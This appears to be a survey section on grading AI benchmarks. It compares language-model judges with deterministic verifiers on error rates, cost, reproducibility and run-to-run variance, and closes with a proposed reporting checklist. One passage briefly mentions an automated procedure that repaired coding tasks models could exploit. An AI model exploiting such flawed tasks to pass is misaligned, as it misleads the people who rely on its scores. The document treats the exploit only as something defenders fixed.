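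Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that benchmarks shouldn't use language models to check proofs. If the model being tested writes its proof in Lean, Lean's kernel can check every step, and the judge only has to decide whether the formal theorem matches the intended one. The theorem statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so a person can check it too.

This division gives the strongest guarantee of the three combinations, because no mistake by the judge can make an invalid proof pass. The judge can still approve a wrong statement, as GPT-5.5 did with about a tenth of the incorrect statements in the tests by Mei and Douglas. People can prevent this by checking each statement once if the benchmark supplies them, but if the model under test writes its own, somebody has to check one for every answer.

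*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) gives an example of a failure that can occur when the model under test contributes to the specification. A verifier passed all 42 of its own test cases, but the model had divided the problem into the wrong parts, so the verifier checked the wrong questions.

The approach also excludes a lot of mathematics. A model may find a correct proof but fail to express it in Lean. *QEDBENCH* avoids formal proofs because of the cost of preparing them. A benchmark of proofs in ordinary mathematical prose still needs human graders or a language-model judge.

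### Which way the errors go

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model. As a rough generalisation, they add that answer-matching rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while judges that write out their verdicts err mostly by accepting wrong ones.

The generalisation about judges fits MATH-500 and the proofs in *QEDBENCH*, but not most of the recent measurements in which the judge had a reference answer. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected correct answers far more often than it accepted wrong ones, and all the judges in *Legal Research Bench* leaned towards rejection. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. It accepted 3% of the answers that people considered incorrect and rejected 15% of those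 they considered correct, partly because it penalised accurate but incomplete answers.

The broader finding is better supported. Qwen3-14B leaned towards acceptance in biology and rejection in mathematics, so the same model can err in different directions depending on what it checks. A reference answer also changes the task, because the judge can reject any answer that departs from it. Without one, the judge has to find a mistake before it has grounds to reject a convincing proof.

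The wording of the prompt matters as well, and one could count this as part of who built the grader. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tests current models with prompts of different lengths on about 250 items:

| Judge | Errors with the basic prompt | Errors with the long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 5, all false rejections |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1, a false acceptance | 44, of which 5 were false acceptances |
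| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13, of which 9 were false acceptances | 17, of which 5 were false acceptances |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13, all false acceptances | 5, all false acceptances |

The long prompt turned Claude Haiku 4.5 from a mostly lenient judge into a mostly strict one. It made DeepSeek V4 Pro much less accurate and Gemini 3.7 Flash more accurate, without changing the direction of Gemini's errors. An error rate measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to the same judge with a different prompt, so a benchmark builder who edits the prompt has to measure both kinds of error again.

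## Cost, scale and reproducibility

A deterministic verifier is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to run. A model judge takes much less work to set up, but each verdict costs money. The verifier becomes cheaper overall once it has graded enough answers, but most benchmarks fall far short of that number.

### Building a verifier or paying a judge

Five researchers spent about 860 person-hours on ChomskyBench's 115 tasks, or 7.5 hours per task. This includes designing the tasks and writing the generators, so the verifiers alone took less time. Dong and colleagues report that conventional programs solve the tasks in under a millisecond.

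Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured what judges cost in September 2026. They had three inexpensive models give about 5,000 verdicts each on texts such as chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies, one marking criterion at a time. The table shows how many answers to a single task a judge would have to grade before it cost more than a verifier for that task, assuming work costs $60 an hour. One column counts all 7.5 hours toward the verifier's cost, and the other assumes that the verifier alone takes one hour.

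| Judge | Cost of 1,000 verdicts | Break-even at 7.5 hours per task | Break-even at 1 hour per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | 1,216,000 answers | 162,000 answers |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.84 | 536,000 | 71,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.11 | 109,000 | 14,600 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (estimate) | about $12 | 37,500 | 5,000 |

The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro assumes that it uses as many tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) as Gemini 3.8 Flash, at roughly three times the price per token.

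The experiments Dong and colleagues describe needed about 5,000 verdicts in total, or 44 per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash could have given them for about $21, so saving money is a poor reason to write verifiers for a benchmark of this size. But a language-model judge wouldn't have saved most of the work, because somebody would still have to write a simulator to compute the correct values that the judge compares with the model's.

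A verifier costs less per task if it can grade many tasks. Suppose a program that compares DFAs takes 40 hours to write and test, at a cost of $2,400. Spread over 1,000 exercises, that is $2.40 each, and the program becomes cheaper than Gemini 3.8 Flash after about 580 answers per exercise. The running cost also matters more in training, where a model may produce millions of answers. Two million verdicts would cost $740 with GPT-5.6 Luna and about $8,200 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

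Speed is rarely the deciding factor in choosing a grader. On ChomskyBench, the tested models' average time to answer a task at each level ranged from 10 seconds to six minutes, so a grader that needs a few seconds adds little time. GPT-5.6 Luna produced its 5,003 verdicts in 14 minutes by processing many requests at once.

### Costs that the price per verdict leaves out

*SP^2DPO* (2026) lists the factors in a judge's cost: the number of items, calls per item, tokens read and written per call, token prices, and an allowance for retries. A judge that checks three criteria separately and repeats each check 16 times makes 48 calls per answer, which would raise the price of a Gemini 3.8 Flash verdict from 0.4 cents to 20 cents.

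More expensive tools aren't reliably more accurate. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares tools that check bibliography entries and finds that language models cost about a hundred times as much per entry as rule-based tools. Letting a model look things up multiplied its cost by 2.2 to 4.4. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a middling false-positive rate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the cheapest, had the second-lowest.

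A decision model is a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch paid 1.3 cents per 1,000 verdicts for one called Jev. In 27 comparisons with the three language-model judges, Jev was significantly less accurate in four and significantly more accurate in four. But it made much the same mistakes as the judges. When Jev was most confident and wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if their errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these judges saved money, but because of the shared mistakes, it was at most 2.7 points more accurate than using the best single judge.

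Running a test suite can cost more than using a cheap language-model judge. If the tests for a software patch occupy four processor cores for five minutes, at five cents per core-hour, they cost 1.7 cents per patch, about four times the price of a verdict from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Human labour costs far more than any of this. A benchmark builder should know a judge's two error rates before publishing its scores, and measuring a rate of about 10% to within five points takes roughly 140 labelled answers. At five minutes per answer, labelling 280 answers to measure both rates takes 23 hours and costs $1,400, as much as 340,000 verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The builder has to repeat some of that work whenever the prompt or the model changes. A verifier needs an audit too, but its error rates stay the same until somebody edits the code or the kind of answers changes.

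Test suites also need upkeep. Revising SWE-Bench Pro took engineers about 50 minutes per task. Language models can do some of these repairs cheaply. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that repaired nine of eleven exploitable coding tasks for $3.60 in total.

### A repeatable verdict can be wrong

A grader is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Its verdict is correct if it agrees with what the question asks. A published score is reproducible if other people can obtain it later from what the benchmark's builders released. Determinism guarantees neither correctness nor reproducibility, though Dong and colleagues promise all three together.

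A verifier with a faulty reference machine repeats its error on every run, so rerunning the benchmark can't reveal the error. A language-model judge that makes the same mistake in six runs out of ten is less consistent, but its varying verdicts show that something is wrong.

Results from deterministic verifiers can also become hard to reproduce when the software around them changes. Lean 4 had its first stable release in September 2023, and new versions appear every few months. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, a benchmark written for one version of Lean and its mathematics library can stop compiling within months. Verdicts can also change, since a proof that exploited the bug in Lean's "apply?" command may pass in a version before 4.20.0 and fail in a later one.

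Updating a benchmark can change its difficulty even if the mathematics stays the same. One ProofNet exercise concerns perfect sets, which are closed sets that equal their set of cluster points. When ProofNet came out, Lean's library had no definition of a perfect set, so the exercise stated these conditions in full. The library has since added a definition and many theorems about it, and a later version of the exercise uses that definition. A mathematician would treat the two versions as the same exercise, but in Lean a proof of one doesn't count as a proof of the other until somebody proves them equivalent.

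A benchmark can exist in several versions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used variants of miniF2F, and researchers often don't specify which one they used. Two teams can then report different scores for the same model on "miniF2F" without either having made a mistake.

Benchmark builders usually make scores reproducible by version pinning, which means recording and keeping the exact version of every program and library that affects the verdict. Pinning also preserves any bugs in those versions, so it doesn't make the scores more accurate. If the builders later fix a bug, they can grade the saved answers with both the old and new graders and publish both scores, so that readers can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a corrected grader.

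A time limit makes a verdict depend on the computer's speed, since an equivalence check that takes nine minutes on one machine may exceed a ten-minute limit on another. Limiting the checker's steps instead of its running time avoids this. Random test inputs can also lead a checker to give identical answers different verdicts, as the validator used by Shelat and colleagues could. Using the same inputs for every answer prevents this.

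### How much judges vary between runs

Users can fix a hosted judge's version and set its temperature to zero, so that it should always choose the most probable next token. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested whether this makes verdicts repeatable. Ten models answered open-ended prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Four judges compared each answer with a fixed baseline answer, and each judge repeated every comparison ten times. The table gives the probability that two runs disagree on a comparison.

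| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Ayyagari didn't establish the cause, but rounding is a likely one. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and a server may change the order depending on which other requests it is processing. If two next tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore all the text that follows.

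As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These differences largely averaged out over hundreds of prompts, and the top one, three and five models in Gemini's rankings were the same in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

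In other measurements, judges also differed widely in how often they repeated their verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to zero reduced disagreement between runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.6 Luna, which doesn't allow a temperature of zero, repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items when Rao and Callison-Burch ran it twice. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench conversations. In most of these tasks, the judge decides which answer is better or how good an answer is. Judges would probably vary less if they only had to compare a short answer with a reference.

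Small variations in a judge's scores matter when models are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran its judge ten times on samples of 200 answers. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the differences between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical difference between adjacent models in the ranking.

A deterministic grader would not make model rankings exact, because the choice of questions also adds uncertainty. Ayyagari found that, with Gemini as the judge, Arena-Hard scores could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models. Averaging the judge's runs for each prompt did not change that number. On ChomskyBench, which has 115 tasks, o3's accuracy of 27.8% has a standard error of about four points, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. That error is nearly as large as o3's 4.3-point lead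 over Qwen3-235B, which scored 23.5%.

Replacing a judge usually changes the results more than rerunning it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of the model pairs on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari also tested 15 expected rankings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every run with Gemini, but only eight held in every run with every judge.

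A benchmark's builders may have to replace its judge if the provider withdraws the model. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but Google retired the older one from its platform during the study. If a judge's weights are downloadable, the builders can keep a copy, though differences in hardware and software may still change some verdicts.

### What errors do to a comparison

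On MATH-500, the rule's error rates were α = 0% (false acceptances) and β = 10.4% (false rejections), and the judge's were α = 33.6% and β = 16.2%. Put into the score formula, p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α, they show how misleading a single score can be. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the rule gives

0.60 × 0.896 + 0.40 × 0 = 53.8%,

and the judge gives

0.60 × 0.838 + 0.40 × 0.336 = 63.7%.

The judge is by far the worse grader, but its score is closer to the truth because its errors happen to nearly cancel out, with slightly more false acceptances than false rejections.

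The difference between the graders becomes clear when they have to separate two models. Suppose a second model is right 70% of the time. Both graders shrink the ten-point gap by the factor 1 − α − β. A smaller gap takes more questions to detect. If s₁ and s₂ are the two average scores, the number of questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level is approximately

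7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)².

| Grader | Model that is right 60% of the time | Model that is right 70% of the time | Gap | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 points | 350 |
| Rule | 53.8% | 62.7% | 9.0 points | 470 |
| Judge | 63.7% | 68.7% | 5.0 points | 1,390 |

The judge needs about three times as many questions as the rule, which would cancel much of its price advantage if people had to write the extra 920. The formula assumes that each model answers a separate sample of questions. If both models answer the same questions, as on most benchmarks, fewer are usually enough, but the judge still needs more than the rule.

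More questions don't help if the error rates differ between models. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time but often leaves out the required box, so the grader rejects 20% of its correct answers. Model B is right only 62% of the time, but it follows the format closely and loses 5%. If the grader accepts no wrong answers, the scores are

A: 0.70 × 0.80 = 56.0%

B: 0.62 × 0.95 = 58.9%

If a grader ranks the weaker model first, a larger benchmark would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. *EuroLLM-22B* reported such a case, in which human grading reversed the order of a Gemma and a Qwen model.

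### Correcting a score for known errors

If the error rates are known, one can solve the score formula for the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true accuracy = (observed score − α) / (1 − α − β).

For the judge's score of 63.7%, this gives (0.637 − 0.336) / 0.502, or 60%.

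α and β are estimated from answers that people have labelled, so they have errors too. If the estimate of α is five points too high, the corrected score in this example falls to about 56%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how uncertainty in the labelled sample and the benchmark carries over to the corrected score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when 1 − α − β is small, because dividing by it magnifies every error. With α = 50% and β = 40%, for example, the correction would magnify errors in the observed score tenfold.

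If the correction uses the same error rates for both models, it will raise both scores in the same proportion and leave B wrongly ahead of A. To recover the right order, the benchmark's builders would need labelled answers from each model, from which they could estimate that the grader rejects 20% of A's correct answers and 5% of B's.

### Generated questions

A program that verifies answers can often help generate questions too. Generators like ChomskyBench's make memorised answers less useful and let benchmark builders increase the difficulty as models improve.

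*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) generates all 4,800 of its questions. They are about Petri nets, diagrams that model systems where several things happen at once. A net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move the net from one state to the next. When a transition fires, it takes tokens from its input places and puts tokens in its output places. It can fire only if its input places hold enough tokens.

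Suppose place A holds two tokens, B holds one and C holds none. Transition t takes one token from A and one from B and puts one in C, while transition u moves a token from C to B. At first only t can fire, then only u, then t and u once more. After these four firings, the only token left is in B and neither transition can fire, so the net is deadlocked. It has passed through five different states, including the initial one.

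PetriBench has six kinds of questions. Two ask for a whole number, either the fewest firings that put a given number of tokens in a place or the number of different states the net can reach within a set number of firings. The other four are yes-or-no questions about whether a transition can never fire, whether it can always fire again eventually, whether the net can reach a deadlock, and whether the number of tokens stays below some limit.

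Some of these questions can take an extremely long time to decide for an arbitrary net. For most of them, Koussios and colleagues start from a structure whose answer they know and add paths and cycles that don't change it. They then check every question with a solver or a counterexample. For questions about the number of reachable states, they generate the net first and have a solver count them.

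| Model and reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 95.3% | 80.9% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 96.8% | 74.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, high | 57.8% | 34.0% | 27.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 31.1% | 25.5% |

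Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest score on the easy questions but scores 36 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the hard ones. A benchmark with a fixed set of easy questions would not have shown this difference.

Guessing alone scores about 25%, because random answers are right half the time on the yes-or-no questions and almost never on the others, and each group counts for half of the total. Claude Haiku 4.5's 25.5% on the hard questions is therefore no evidence that it could solve any of them.

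Guessing also shrinks the gaps between models. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, its average score is k + (1 − k)/2, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 10-point difference in score. The grader makes no mistakes, but the effect is the same as if it accepted half of all wrong answers. A benchmark could prevent guessing "yes" on the deadlock question by also asking for the sequence of firings that leads to the deadlock, which a program can replay. A "no" is harder to support, because it requires showing that no possible sequence leads to a deadlock.

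The wording of generated questions can also affect scores. Koussios and colleagues describe each net as a compact list of connections. When they gave four models the same nets in a longer standard format, average accuracy rose by about six points at every level of difficulty.

An unlimited supply of generated questions gives precise scores on the question types that the generator covers, but no information about others. A single error in the generator may also make thousands of questions wrong, whereas an error in writing a question by hand affects only that question. Checking the questions with a separate solver, as Koussios and colleagues do, is therefore more important than it is for a handwritten benchmark.

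### Questions that exact graders leave out

When a question has a short, definite answer, the choice of grader often makes little difference. *TimeWarp* uses deterministic verifiers for most of its tasks, and after some normalisation their verdicts agreed with a judge's 99.87% of the time. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, compared a GPT-5 judge with fixed rules on questions with whole-number answers. The two agreed on 99.31% of the replies from which the rules could extract a final answer. But the rules could extract one from only 74.1% of the 95,072 replies, so a benchmark using only the rules would have had to discard the rest or mark them wrong.

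Benchmarks lose more coverage earlier, when their builders choose the questions. TimeWarp needs a judge for only two subjective goals because nearly all its tasks have definite answers. ServiceNow reworded the WebArena question about customers' criticisms and describes this as a change from subjective summarisation to objective retrieval.

If many benchmarks include only tasks that programs can check, their combined scores may be a poor measure of performance on other work. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on verifiable tasks from its performance on open-ended ones. Training may contribute to this gap, because developers can automatically reward a model for millions of answers that a program can check, while feedback on a research plan or a summary is slower and less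 reliable. If so, benchmarks with exact graders mainly test models on the kind of task the models have been trained on most.

A benchmark can use exact grading where it fits and human or model judges elsewhere, but it should report each grader's scores separately, because readers can't tell from a single average how much each grader contributed to it.

### What a benchmark should report about its grader

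Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard for verifiers in training, and Ayyagari proposes one for judges. Most of their recommendations apply to any benchmark. Together with the problems described above, they suggest the following list:

1. **Identity.** The exact version of the verifier, its libraries and the extraction code, including settings. For a judge, also the provider, the model version, the full prompt, the temperature and the dates of the runs.
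2. **Coverage.** The share of answers on which the grader reached no verdict, for each model, and how the score treats them.
3. **Error rates.** False acceptances and false rejections with confidence intervals, measured on answers from the models being compared. The report should state who labelled the answers and how often the labellers disagreed.
4. **Repeatability.** For a judge, the share of verdicts that change between runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and results from more than one judge. For a verifier or test suite, any time limits and random inputs.
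5. **Precision.** A confidence interval for each score that takes account of the limited number of questions, the pairs of models that the benchmark can't separate, and the score that guessing would produce.
6. **Scope.** The types of question that the builders left out or reworded because the grader couldn't handle them.
7. **Cost.** The hours of human work and the price of a complete run, so that others can judge whether they can afford to repeat it.
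8. **Changes.** Every correction to the questions, the reference answers or the grader, with scores before and after.

The complete text of every model's replies is the most useful thing to publish alongside this list. Anyone who doubts a verdict can check it, and if a judge becomes unavailable or a verifier turns out to have a bug, other people can regrade the same replies without paying to run the models again.
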